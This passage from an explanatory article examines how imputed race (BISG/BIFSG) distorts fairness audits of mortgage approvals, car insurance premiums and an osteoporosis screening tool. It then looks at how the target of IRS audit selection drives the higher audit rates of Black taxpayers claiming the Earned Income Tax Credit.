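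Requiring more certainty before assigning a race made labelling worse. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum probability from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%. The remaining applicants lived in the most segregated areas, where income and approval rates differ especially widely between neighbourhoods.

### Opposite verdicts from the same probabilities

In the mortgage data, the two methods' errors had opposite signs. The estimated gaps themselves can also have opposite signs, as in this invented example with four neighbourhoods of equal size:

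| White share of applicants | Approval rate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | White |
| 60% | 50% | White |
| 40% | 80% | Black |
| 10% | 60% | Black |

Labelling gives average approval rates of 65% for White applicants and 70% for Black applicants, while weighting gives 70% and 65%. The gap reverses because labelling counts the two mixed neighbourhoods as heavily as the two segregated ones. Under weighting, the mixed neighbourhoods affect the gap much less because they contribute similar numbers of applicants to both groups.

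Either answer could be right. Weighting is correct if neighbours of different races have equal approval rates, and labelling is correct if Black applicants' approval rate is about 15 points higher than their White neighbours'.

Labelling and weighting can also both get the direction of a disparity wrong. The settings of one simulation by Chen and colleagues imply that the supposedly disadvantaged group's approval rate is about 4 points higher than the other group's. By my calculation, labelling would make it appear 31 points lower, and weighting 12 points lower.

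An auditor who knows only the overall approval rate and racial mix of each neighbourhood can only narrow the true gap to a wide range. In the example with two neighbourhoods, the 73% and 27% approval rates fit any true gap from 14 points in B's favour to 94 points in A's favour. Some researchers, including some who study racial disparities in US tax audits, report such a range instead of a single estimate.

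The race estimates can also affect which model a company chooses. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, guessed defendants' race from surnames in the COMPAS data. The measured disparity was about 0.02 with the guessed race and above 0.10 with the recorded race. Random forests looked fairer than decision trees, a simpler type of model, when race was guessed, but were less fair when the recorded race was used.

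### Solving for the group rates

A third method uses the probabilities in a regression. If everyone in a group has the same chance of approval, whatever their surname and address, then among people with a probability p of being White,

approval rate = p × White approval rate + (1 − p) × Black approval rate.

People with different values of p provide different equations, so an auditor can solve for the two group rates.

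The assumption is hard to satisfy. In the example with two neighbourhoods, the method gives impossible approval rates of 108% for A and −8% for B because living in the high-income neighbourhood improves an applicant's chances regardless of group.

In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), from the company Stratyfy, reduce this problem by estimating race from surnames alone. They also adjust the probabilities for applicants' incomes. On partly simulated mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 2.2 percentage points with their method and 10.6 with weighting. Dropping the address makes each person's race less certain, so the method needs more data. It still fails if surname affects approval among people of the same race. For example, Asian Americans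 named Gupta might be approved more often than other Asian Americans if their incomes are higher.

### Regression audits of insurance prices

Many audits use a regression to adjust for other factors that affect a price, such as age. Each racial group's coefficient is its average difference in price from a reference group after those adjustments.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang tested how using race labels from BIFSG affects an audit. They used data on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium quoted online for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code.

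By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. The mixture with imputed race works as follows:

1. Among people labelled Black, 74% were Black, 22% were White and the rest belonged to other groups. Averaging the true group differences in these proportions puts their premiums $2.08 above those of White voters.
2. Among people labelled White, 11% were Black and others were Asian, Hispanic or of another race. The same calculation puts their premiums $0.37 above those of White voters.
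3. The expected difference between the two labels is therefore $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71.

Mixing should make the disparity look about a third smaller. But when the researchers compared premiums using the imputed labels, the difference was larger than the true one:

| Monthly difference from White voters | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
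| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The mixing calculation assumes that mislabelled people pay the average premium for their true group, but labelling errors depend on where people live. Black voters in mostly White areas, where premiums tend to be lower, are more likely to be labelled "White", and White voters in mostly Black areas, where premiums tend to be higher, are more likely to be labelled "Black". The labels therefore exaggerate differences between places, as in the mortgage data.

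Adjusting for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the difference for Black voters to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with imputed race. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted differences were almost the same with either measure of race.

The dataset probably makes location matter more than it would in an insurer's own records, because its premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, while real premiums also depend on factors such as driving history. The direction of the disparity never changed, so an auditor using imputed race would have correctly found that minority voters' premiums were higher but misjudged the size of the gap.

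The researchers also prove that mislabelling makes the groups look more alike on average if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. They describe the errors between Black and White voters as roughly balanced, but BIFSG labelled about 140,000 Black voters as White and 82,000 White voters as Black.

The verdict of a regression audit can change even when the race data stay the same. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that standard significance tests assume random variation in the outcome, whereas a pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same price. They tested whether a pricing factor was acting as a proxy for race in premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers. Their corrected formula showed a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at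 16 the effect was also large enough to count as a violation. The study used ZIP codes instead of individual customers, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the insurers.

### An osteoporosis tool under assumed errors

An auditor who can't check imputed race against self-reported race can still test how much error in the imputed race would change a conclusion. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues did this in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) for SCORE, a tool that helps doctors decide which patients to test for osteoporosis.

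They built their own version from the insurance records of women on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. The model used age, fractures, weight, oestrogen use and rheumatoid arthritis to predict an osteoporosis diagnosis within six months of a fracture. They then estimated each racial group's false positive and false negative rates by weighting 100,000 test records.

Errors in estimated race can distort a group's false negative rate when they are related to the tool's own errors. Suppose the estimated probabilities add up to 100 Hispanic women with osteoporosis, of whom the tool missed 30 and caught 70, for a false negative rate of 30%. If the true numbers are 20% higher in both categories, they are 36 and 84, and the rate is still 30%. If the true number is 20% higher among missed cases but 20% lower among caught cases, they are 36 and 56, and the rate is 39%.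 If those errors are reversed, the numbers are 24 and 84, and the rate is 22%.

Wastvedt and colleagues tested five levels of error in estimated race. Two came from the measured accuracy of BISG and a modified BIFSG, and the other three assumed that each group's estimated share was wrong by 5%, 10% or 20%. When race errors were unrelated to the tool's errors, some differences in false positive rates remained even at high levels of race error. In the worst case, with 20% error and race errors perfectly related to the tool's errors, the possible ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the data no longer established any disparity. At the level of error measured for the modified BIFSG, the results barely changed.

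The researchers also combined both error rates into one measure of the tool's benefit. The measured benefit was highest for Black and Hispanic women and lower for White and American Indian or Alaska Native women, though large, related errors could shrink these differences.

They think the two kinds of error are unlikely to be related, because they see no reason why women with osteoporosis would have names unusual for their race or live where few people share their race. But the outcome label is a recorded diagnosis, which requires a doctor to test for the disease. If testing varies by neighbourhood, addresses affect both the race estimates and the label, so the errors could be related.

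The analysis is also less useful for small groups. An earlier evaluation of BISG found an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups but only 0.61, not far above chance, for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The analysis left out Asian American and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because the researchers couldn't find accurate osteoporosis rates for them.

### How often a repeated audit changes its mind

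When switching to a different race proxy changes a conclusion, some of the change may come from ordinary variation between runs. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how large that variation can be.

Each audit in the study compared five ways of training a model on American census data and recommended one, using a fixed rule for trading off fairness and accuracy. Tomar hid the race and sex of some or all of the people from the training methods, and the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons with audits that used the complete data. But when Tomar kept all the data on race and sex and reran the audit with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons.

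A "flip" here means a change in the recommended training method, not a change from fair to unfair. Many flips were between methods with almost equal results. When Tomar counted only flips where the winning method led by at least one percentage point in both audits, the flip rate with hidden data fell from 37.3% to 18.1%.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because changing the seed also changed the sample of people, while hiding data did not. Changing the seed on a fixed sample would probably have produced fewer flips, and some of the missing-data results might then have exceeded that lower rate.

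When everyone's race and sex are hidden, three of the five methods produce identical models. Counting these models as one gives flips in 43.7% of comparisons. The audit originally treated them as separate and chose between them alphabetically, which gave a rate of 60.2%, seemingly above the baseline.

The study doesn't show that missing race data are harmless, because Tomar hid the data only from the training methods and measured fairness with complete data, which a lender without race data couldn't do. It does show that a flip rate needs a baseline. Suppose that replacing self-reported race with imputed race changes the verdict in 30% of audits. If drawing a new sample with the same race data changes it in 28%, there is little reason to attribute the flips to imputation. If a new sample changes it in only 2%, imputation probably causes most of them.

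### Regulators and imputed race

Lending regulators have used imputed race in their own investigations, while insurance regulators have asked companies to test themselves:

| Regulator | Use of imputed race |
|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (federal) | Used BISG in its own fair-lending work and published its method in 2014 |
| Colorado Division of Insurance | Proposed in September 2023 that life insurers use BIFSG in annual tests |
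| New York Department of Financial Services | Since July 2024, has encouraged insurers to measure disparities and allowed them to infer race by accepted statistical methods |

The best-known lending case ended in 2013 with a $98 million penalty against the car lender Ally. Cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed by 2016. Critics objected that the estimates exaggerated disparities, as Chen and colleagues would expect from labelling. However, Fisher and colleagues note that the bureau's 2014 report didn't explain how it turned probabilities into disparities. In November 2025 they still described such estimates as routinely required for fair-lending compliance, although the law doesn't prescribe BISG.

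Colorado's 2021 insurance law requires insurers to test their use of outside consumer data and algorithms. Under the 2023 draft rule, life insurers would use a regression to compare approvals and premiums by imputed race, adjusting for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy. A disparity that was statistically significant and above a set size would trigger further tests. In 2024 an industry group proposed allowing other imputation methods and also adjusting for the output of the insurer's model. That adjustment would leave out any disparity already built into the model's scores.

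In early 2026, Xin and colleagues still described Colorado's rule as a draft, and New York required no particular method. It's unclear whether either state has changed its position since, or how much federal lending regulators still rely on BISG in late 2026.

The choice of race data would matter under any rule with a fixed limit. With adjustments for age and sex only, the difference in monthly premiums between Black and White voters in the North Carolina data was $2.55 by self-reported race and $3.26 by imputed race. If a regulator allowed differences of up to $3, the same premiums would pass with self-reported race and fail with imputed race.

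## Choosing tax returns to audit: which underpayment counts

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), doesn't record taxpayers' race. It also has to decide which kind of underpayment its audits should look for. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied both problems. They estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers several times as often as others, then showed that among one large group of taxpayers a different target would reverse the gap. (An audit here means an examination of someone's tax return, not a check on an algorithm.)

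Elzayn and colleagues, a team that included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, released a working paper in January 2023. They published the final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

Being selected for an audit is a burden. About 70% of audits are letters asking for proof of something on the return. The IRS often holds back the refund until the audit is over, and it generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time.

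### Underpayment that only an audit reveals

The main data were about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed, which covered 0.53% of returns. These data are enough to compare audit rates, but not to tell whether the IRS picked the right people, because it learns how much someone underpaid only by auditing them.

Suppose the IRS audited only returns that claimed children. Its records would contain many ineligible children and almost no hidden business income, however common it was. A model trained on those records would learn to look for ineligible children, and nobody could use the records to work out what a different audit policy would have found. Medical records have the same problem because they lack results for patients who were never tested.

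The researchers therefore also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014. The IRS samples some kinds of return more heavily than others, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, so researchers know the underpayment on every return in the sample. They can then apply any selection rule to the sample and see which taxpayers would have been audited and how much underpaid tax those audits would have found.

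### Two estimates on either side of the truth

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the racial gap in audit rates by weighting and by regression, as in the loan examples.

Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audits a return (1 or 0), B whether the taxpayer is Black (1 or 0), and b the estimated probability of being Black. If the probabilities are accurate on average, then in a large sample

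weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B),

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability. Weighting then understates the gap, as it did in the mortgage data.

The second covariance is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability. This could happen if those taxpayers tend to have lower incomes. Regression attributes the difference in audit rates to race, so its estimate is too high. When both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

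Here is an invented example with 1,000 taxpayers in each of two neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Black taxpayers | Audited | Other taxpayers | Audited | Overall audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 3% | 800 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Second | 800 | 4% | 200 | 2% | 3.6% |

The true audit rates are 3.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Someone who sees only the overall rates and the racial mix would estimate the gap at 1.3 points by weighting and 3.7 points by regression.

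The two estimates always have the same sign, because the weighted one is a fixed fraction of the other (36% in the example and about 60% in the tax data), so their agreement isn't evidence of the gap's direction. If the IRS audited Black taxpayers much less than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, both estimates could be positive while the true gap was negative.

To check the two conditions, the researchers matched taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had reported their race. Both covariances were positive, and records from six other states gave similar results. When the researchers reweighted the North Carolina sample to resemble the whole country, the gap by self-reported race was 1.28 points, inside the range they had estimated nationally:

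| Method | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| Regression | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |

The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou proposed bounds in 2021 that need neither condition, because they allow every racial breakdown of the audits that fits the data. Elzayn and colleagues report that in the tax data these bounds couldn't establish even which group the IRS audited more.

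Bounds of this kind are especially wide when audits are rare. In the invented example, Black taxpayers could have received all 50 audits, since each neighbourhood has more than enough of them, or none. The true gap could then be anything from 5 points in one direction to 5 points in the other. The two conditions narrow the range, and the voter records are good evidence for them, though they cover only part of the country.

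### Audits of people who claim a tax credit

Most of the gap comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a taxpayer with three or more children.

The IRS audited 1.4% of EITC claimants and 0.3% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that explains only about a fifth of the overall racial gap in audit rates in the paper's main breakdown. Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, and this difference explains 70% to 73% of the gap. Other reasonable ways of splitting the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%.

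Intentional discrimination is an unlikely cause. An automated programme called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns, using rules and risk scores that don't include race.

Another possibility is that Black claimants underpay more. To test this, the researchers calculated audit rates among people who had underpaid by similar amounts:

audit rate in a band = share of audited returns in the band × overall audit rate / share of all returns in the band.

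They did this separately for each race. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, 20% of those audited owe between $2,000 and $3,000, and random audits show that 10% of the whole group owes that much. The audit rate in that band is 20% × 3% / 10% = 6%. Without the random audits, the 10% would be unknown.

Black claimants tended to owe more than other claimants. But the IRS audited them at a higher rate in every band of amount owed, so the amount owed couldn't explain the whole gap in audit rates.

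### Overclaimed credits or total tax

Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. An alternative target is total underreported tax, which includes overclaimed credits as well as tax on hidden income.

Elzayn and colleagues compared the two targets on the random-audit sample. For each target, one rule ranked returns by the true amount, which no tax authority could know in advance. Another ranked them by a random forest's prediction, based largely on the information the IRS has. Every rule then selected the top 1.45%, which was the real audit rate for EITC claimants. These are the results by weighting:

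| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total underreported tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses which group is selected for audit more often. The IRS's own algorithm is secret, but the model that predicts overclaimed credits comes close to matching the real audit rates. The IRS also audited the returns that this model ranked highly much more often than the rest. Both facts suggest that the agency's target contributes to the real gap.

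### Who owes the most

Suppose one claimant lists a partner's child who doesn't qualify and receives $6,000 too much in credits. Another hides a large business income, avoiding $12,000 in tax and receiving $3,000 too much in credits. Ranking claimants for audit by excess credits puts the first higher, by $6,000 to $3,000, but ranking them by total underpayment puts the second higher, by $15,000 to $6,000.

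The returns that the two true-amount rules selected differ in the same way:

| Returns selected by true amount | Overclaimed credits | Total underreported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Average overclaimed credits | $8,191 | $3,909 |
| Average underreported tax | $9,595 | $22,578 |
| Listed an ineligible dependant | 80% | 27% |
| Underreported business income | 27% | 86% |

Credits have a maximum value, while hidden income can be any size. Some people with high incomes hide so much that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC, and they owe the largest sums.

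The two kinds of error also differ by race. By the weighted estimate, 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants had listed an ineligible dependant. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is part of the reason. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and an unmarried person generally can't claim a live-in partner's child, even if they help support the child.

Very large amounts of underreported business income were more common among non-Black claimants than among Black claimants. About 2% of non-Black claimants were in the top tenth of such underreporting, compared with 1% of Black claimants. In the top hundredth, the shares were 0.21% and 0.05%, respectively.

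This is why Black claimants can owe more in general and still be audited less under a total-tax rule. Only 1.45% of returns can be audited, so the rule selects the people who owe the most, and what the typical claimant owes hardly matters.

### Predicting any underpayment

A model can also predict whether someone underpaid at all, instead of how much. Suppose one return has a 95% chance of being $500 short and another has a 40% chance of being $20,000 short. A model that predicts whether someone underpaid ranks the first return higher, while a model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because its expected underpayment is $8,000, compared with $475 for the first.

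Predicting whether a taxpayer underpaid at all helps the tax authority keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct. The abstract of the 2023 working paper *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* listed keeping this rate low among the policies that tend to raise audit rates for Black taxpayers. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), selecting people likely to have underreported at least $100 led to more audits of Black taxpayers, while selecting by the predicted amount underreported led to fewer. Smith attributed this to people with low incomes having less opportunity to underreport large sums.

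In the 2024 manuscript, predicting whether claimants underpaid their total tax, rather than by how much, still raised Black claimants' audit rate relative to others'. But predicting whether they overclaimed credits, rather than by how much, narrowed the gap. Since the IRS's main programme targets credits, the researchers reached the more cautious conclusion that this choice doesn't appear to explain the real disparity.

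### Missing fathers

The target doesn't explain the whole gap either. If the IRS had known exactly how much each taxpayer had overclaimed in credits, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points. The model that predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 points, and the actual gap was 1.96 points.

Among claimants who were not in the top 1.45% for overclaimed credits, the model mistakenly selected 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of others. Some of these people may have been just below the cutoff, and a group with more large overclaims will have more such mistakes even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

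The IRS's own data have a clearer flaw. The agency uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, but the father's social security number is often missing. Among returns claiming children for the EITC, it was missing for 54% of those from Black taxpayers and 37% of the rest, while the mother's was missing for about 15% in both groups. This makes eligible Black fathers harder to confirm. That is consistent with the 2023 figures that Stanford HAI reports, in which single men claiming dependants had some of the highest audit rates, at 7.7% for Black men and 3.5% for others.

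The IRS might be able to narrow the gap without changing its target. When the researchers removed six features strongly related to race, their credits model found about as much underpayment but selected considerably fewer Black claimants relative to others.

### Costs and revenue

Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. At the 2014 audit rate, the two prediction models would have had these annual results:

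| | Overclaimed credits | Total underreported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Selected returns with substantial business income | 3% | 93% |
| Cost of audits | $13 million | $134 million |
| Underpayment detected | $2.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

The switch would cost an extra $121 million and detect an extra $1.8 billion in underpayment. Even if each audit took as long as the far more thorough random audits, the extra cost would be $295 million. Not all of the detected underpayment would be collected, though, because some taxpayers appeal and others never pay.

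With a fixed budget of $13 million, the IRS could audit only about 38,000 returns chosen by the total-tax model, roughly a tenth as many as with the credits model. Each would have to yield about $61,000, six times the average for the total-tax model's selections, to match the credits model's total of $2.3 billion. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term. They suggest that it could eventually handle more business cases by post, which would be cheaper.

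They also tested a compromise that kept business returns' share of audits at its 2014 level. The total-tax rules then selected more Black claimants than before, but still fewer than the credits rules did.

### Two real debts

In the care-management case, spending was a proxy for illness, and a hospital with a perfect measure of illness would have had no reason to keep using spending to measure need. For the tax returns, the researchers had nearly perfect measures of both targets, and rules based on the true amounts still gave opposite results, so the reversal doesn't depend on an error in either label. Overclaimed credits and total underreported tax are both money people owe the government, and the first is part of the second.

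Each rule is also fair by its own measure. Ranking by true overclaims treats people with equal overclaims alike, whatever their race, and ranking by total unpaid tax does the same for people who owe the same total. More data can show what each rule would do, but not which debt the IRS should pursue first.

The case for auditing credits first is partly that these audits are cheap. Stanford HAI also mentions that some officials think paying money to people who don't qualify is worse than failing to collect the same amount in tax. But the government loses the same amount either way, and audits of credits fall on people who can least afford a delayed refund. Congress doesn't require the IRS to put credits first. A tax authority might also care about deterring fraud, sparing honest taxpayers or spreading audits fairly across incomes, and none of the simulated rules includes these aims.

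The choice would be label bias if the IRS said it wanted to recover as much unpaid tax as possible but measured unpaid tax by overclaimed credits. Overclaimed credits would then be a proxy that understates what some non-Black claimants owe.

Ordinary audit records of overclaims contain errors too. When a taxpayer doesn't answer the audit letter, the IRS usually records the claim as wrong, even though the person may have qualified. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

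### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was considering switching its focus from EITC overclaims to broader tax issues. In September the IRS (2023) wrote to Wyden that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits of refundable credits by mail in the coming fiscal year and two trials of other ways to select EITC returns. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

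Cutting the number of audits is different from changing the target. If the IRS had halved EITC audits of both groups in 2014, the audit rates would have fallen from 3.00% and 1.04% to 1.50% and 0.52%. The gap would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

In *Prepared Remarks*, Werfel (2023) said he expected to know the effect of the changes several months after the 2024 filing season. ABC News later quoted him in *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* as saying the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of EITC audits.

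The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) credits the IRS with a new EITC risk score and with filling in many of the parents' social security numbers that were missing. But the subcommittee didn't have enough data to judge whether the changes were working. It also couldn't verify the agency's claim that dishonest tax preparers were partly responsible for the disparity. By the agency's estimates, Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers, a difference much too small to explain audit rates about three times as high.

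The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to Williamson and Chen (2026) in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*. Money collected from audits fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the share of refundable credits paid in error rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The shortage of experienced auditors and the rising error rate both give the agency reasons to return to cheap audits of credits.

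Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that, as of September 2026, audits still fell mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers. The IRS doesn't appear to have published the results of its two trials or any audit rates by race since it made the changes, so it's unclear whether the racial gap has narrowed.
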